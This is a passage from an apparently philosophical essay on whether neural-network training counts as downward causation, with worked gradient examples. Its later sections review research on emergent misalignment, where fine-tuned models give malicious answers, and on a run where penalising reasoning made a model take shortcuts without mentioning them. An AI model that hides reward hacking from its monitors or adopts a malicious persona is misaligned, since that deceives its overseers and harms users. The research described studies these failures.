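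Martínez and Moya (2011), in *Natural Selection and Multi-Level Causation*, defend this argument but add that causes run only upward within one generation, and that the downward link appears only over a sequence of generations. A good bite affects which DNA later termites have, but doesn't change the DNA of the termite that bites. The later termites are different wholes, so even if we call this downward causation, no animal is changing its own parts. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whom Umerez (2016) quotes, asks whether selection at a higher level implies downward causation at all, and notes that some philosophers find the notion suspect.

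Training is a better example in this respect, because the network that produces the output is the one whose weights change. Martínez and Moya discuss an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober that shows the difference. Every child in a classroom might read at third-grade level because the school admitted only children who already could, or because each child learned to. Sober thinks natural selection explains traits the way the admissions policy would. It explains why a trait is common in a population, but not why any particular individual has it. Training a network is more like teaching the children.

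Karen Neander replied to Sober that selection also affects which traits can arise next. If gene G3 is a small mutation away from G2 but a large one from G1, the spread of G2 makes G3 more likely to appear. Training is cumulative in the same way, since each step starts from the weights the previous step left.

Campbell believed that every way of gaining knowledge depends on blind variation followed by selection, and he would probably have applied the argument to training too. But ordinary training isn't blind, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight, whereas a termite's mutations occur whether or not they would improve its jaw.

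### Rewarding an answer

Reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection and gives the best case for downward causation. There is no target to copy. The model writes an answer a, a grader gives it a reward r, and the optimizer changes each weight by

Δw = η · r · ∂ln p(a)/∂w

where p(a) is the probability that the model gave to its answer. A rewarded answer becomes more likely next time. (Developers usually subtract an average reward from r, so that worse-than-average answers become less likely.)

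The grader may look only at the answer. It can give the same reward to any network that writes "19", however the network arrived at it. The answer also varies when the network doesn't, because the software draws tokens at random. Suppose a single weight determines whether a model says "yes" or "no", with

p(yes) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) = 0.6

If the grader gives a reward of 1, the weight rises by 0.4η when the software draws "yes" and falls by 0.6η when it draws "no". The network was identical before the draw in both cases, so the difference in how the weight changes is due to the model's output.

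This is real causation from a network's output to its weights, and Craver and Bechtel have no reason to deny it. The disagreement is about whether it is causation from a whole to its parts.

### The optimizer outside the network

The causes in a training step form a chain:

old weights → output → loss → gradient → new weights

The old weights also affect the gradient directly, because the sensitivities depend on them. The output comes before the new weights and isn't made of them, so the two are distinct, as a cause and its effect must be. The chain isn't circular either, for the same reason that the loop between a model's text and its activations isn't.

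The middle of the causal chain from a network's behavior to its weights lies outside the network. The training software calculates the loss and the gradient, and the optimizer changes the weights. If the optimizer is switched off, the network produces the same output but its weights don't change. If a bug in the grader gives a wrong answer a reward of 1, the optimizer makes that answer more likely. The network's behavior therefore affects its weights roughly as an employee's work affects their salary, through someone else's assessment and decision.

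Brains don't have a separate optimizer, since the processes that strengthen a memory are in the brain itself. One could therefore argue that the fair comparison is between a brain and the network, grader and optimizer together, rather than the network alone.

On that view, an earlier stage of the system's activity later changes one of the system's parts, and Krickel's account allows this. But the network is now one component of that system. Its output affects the grader, the grader affects the optimizer, and the optimizer affects the weights, so Craver and Bechtel can analyze the sequence as causation among components. The activity of the larger system is learning, which consists partly in the changes to the weights, so it can't cause those changes any more than Hal's tennis can cause the muscle activity that is part of it.

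### The same behavior with different weights

Widening the system doesn't help meet Woodward's condition of realization independence, which requires a higher-level cause to have the same effect however its lower-level details are arranged. A network's output depends on its weights, so we can test whether training makes the same change to different sets of weights that produce the same behavior.

If a network with two weights, y = w₁ · w₂ · x, is trained on the input x = 1 with the loss ½(y − t)², the gradient for w₁ is (y − t) · w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is (y − t) · w₁.

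| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output | Target | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.25) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | (−0.125, −1) |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | (−0.5, −0.25) |
| (2, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | (0.125, 1) |

The networks in the top two rows both compute y = 0.5x, so they behave identically on every input, and they have the same target and loss. Yet training mostly changes w₂ in the first and w₁ in the second. With η = 0.1, one step changes the first network's weights from (2, 0.25) to (2.0125, 0.35) and raises its output to about 0.70. One step changes the second network's weights from (0.5, 1) to (0.55, 1.025) and raises its output to about 0.56. So a network's behavior on every input, together with the target, doesn't determine how its weights will change or even how it will behave after the next step.

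The result also depends on the optimizer, but changing the optimizer doesn't remove the dependence on the individual weights. On its first step, the widely used optimizer Adam ignores the size of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the loss. It would increase both weights equally in both networks. But the weights (−2, −0.25) also give an output of 0.5, and there Adam would decrease both weights.

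Membrane voltage doesn't satisfy realization independence perfectly either, but it does so fairly generally. In training, every update depends on the sensitivities, so the arrangement of the weights nearly always matters.

A defender could choose a less detailed effect, such as "the weights change in a way that lowers the loss". This holds for both networks if the steps are small enough. If training continues in very small steps until the output reaches 1, one network ends with weights of about (2.04, 0.49) and the other with about (0.83, 1.20), and both compute y = x. Training on behavior reliably produces a certain later behavior, at least on the training inputs, but not any particular change in the parts.

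### Reward as the cause

Another answer is to hold the network fixed and treat the reward as the cause. The table shows the weights (2, 0.25) with targets of 1 and 0. The output and loss are the same in both cases, but the gradients point in opposite directions. Likewise, changing the reward for a given answer changes the update proportionally, because Δw is proportional to r. Developers can set the reward freely without touching the network, which makes it close to an ideal intervention. The update also doesn't depend on how the grader arrived at the reward, so a reward of 1 has the same effect whether it comes from a person or a program.

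This seems right, and it explains why developers think of rewards as the way to control training. But the reward is a number that the grader produces, so it is neither the network's behavior nor something made of weights. If the grader scores the same answer differently, the weights change differently even though the network did the same thing. Reward is therefore like membrane voltage, a legitimate cause that is separate from the parts it affects.

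Holding the network fixed is also a much stronger restriction than any the voltage case needed. A given voltage opens channels in much the same way in many neurons, but a given reward changes the weights of every network differently, and its effect on the same network is different a few steps later. Even in one network, two answers that receive the same reward lead to different updates, as "yes" and "no" did above.

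### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

An update depends on the existing weights, so we might expect training to build on existing mechanisms. In the two-weight network, w₂ gets the larger update when w₁ is large, because w₁ then magnifies the effect of any change in w₂. Training tends to make big changes where they can already affect the network's output.

An older study of fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts) supports this expectation. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave the model Llama-7B descriptions of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F", and so on) and asked what one of them contained. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, while two versions trained further on arithmetic were right 82% of the time.

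Prakash and colleagues identified 72 attention heads in the original model that did the task as well as the whole model when the other heads were switched off. In the arithmetic models, the same 72 heads alone had an accuracy of 72% or 73%, about 88% of each full model's accuracy. Random sets of 72 heads almost never produced the right answer. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found larger circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original 72.

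They also copied activations between models. The heads that retrieve the object's name seem to have improved most, because copying their output from an arithmetic model into the original raised the original's accuracy to the arithmetic model's level. For this one task, at least, the mechanism was largely the same but worked better, with many more heads contributing.

The study's arithmetic training never scored the model's answers about boxes. Doing arithmetic still changed the heads that track boxes, presumably because some of the same weights serve both tasks. This result also counts against a simple account in which behavior shapes the parts responsible for it.

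### Features behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also have harmful side effects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. They called this emergent misalignment, and it largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

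To find what had changed inside the model, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used the same prompts to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, instead of comparing different prompts in one model. From the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder, they selected 1,000 based on how much their activity had increased, tested each by steering, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them.

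The steering matters because fine-tuning might raise a feature's activity and change the answers without the first causing the second. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models, with features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play becoming more active and features for refusal and for being an assistant becoming less active. Steering reduced the rate of misaligned answers to as little as about 1%.

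Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries very little information about what kind of model training should produce. They suggest that it could still cause such a broad change because the model already had a representation of a malicious character. The reward affected the weights, but the result depended partly on what the network already contained.

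Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this idea on a model with 14 billion weights. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same responses twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations defined a small set of directions, a "persona subspace". Nadaf then intervened on it in several ways:

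| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune as usual | 27.7% |
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Add the subspace to the original model's activations, without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% |

Removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference, and neither did removing the persona subspace from the weight gradient instead of the activations. The experiment suggests that the effect of training on bad answers depends on what the activations can represent at the time. But removing the persona subspace from the activations also stopped the model from learning the bad answers, so it may have prevented misalignment partly by preventing learning.

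Nadaf also compared the first update on insecure code with the first update on identical code that the prompt described as educational. The insecure version pushed the model more toward malicious answers in 69% of 75 groups of prompts. The model had to reproduce the same text in both cases, so the difference came from the prompt and the activations it caused. The difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and ordinary chat pushed in the same direction more strongly than insecure code did. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code did not give more malicious answers than the others.

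*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes another account of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters distinct. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that how far the misalignment spreads depends on the method of fine-tuning, further evidence that the training data alone don't determine the outcome. Narrow datasets may exaggerate all these effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that such datasets are an unrealistic stand-in for full training and that researchers should mix in harmless data.

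### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can observe a model's behavior much more easily than its mechanisms, so they may reward a change in behavior without getting the internal change they want. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

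The share probably did not rise just because the model took fewer of the shortcuts it mentioned. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If shortcuts themselves rose by that much, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It was a small run and not part of any production model.

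These figures describe only what the model wrote and did. The training might have weakened whatever leads the model to write about shortcuts without changing whatever leads it to take them. It might also have produced a new way of taking shortcuts that needs less written reasoning. Either change would lower the penalty, just as different pairs of weights can give the same output. Only experiments on the model's components could distinguish the two.

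Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning, but avoiding such penalties may not be enough to keep the reasoning informative. A research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, trained language models in simple environments and penalized them only for mentioning in their final answers that they had cheated. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so an update that changes one can easily change the other.
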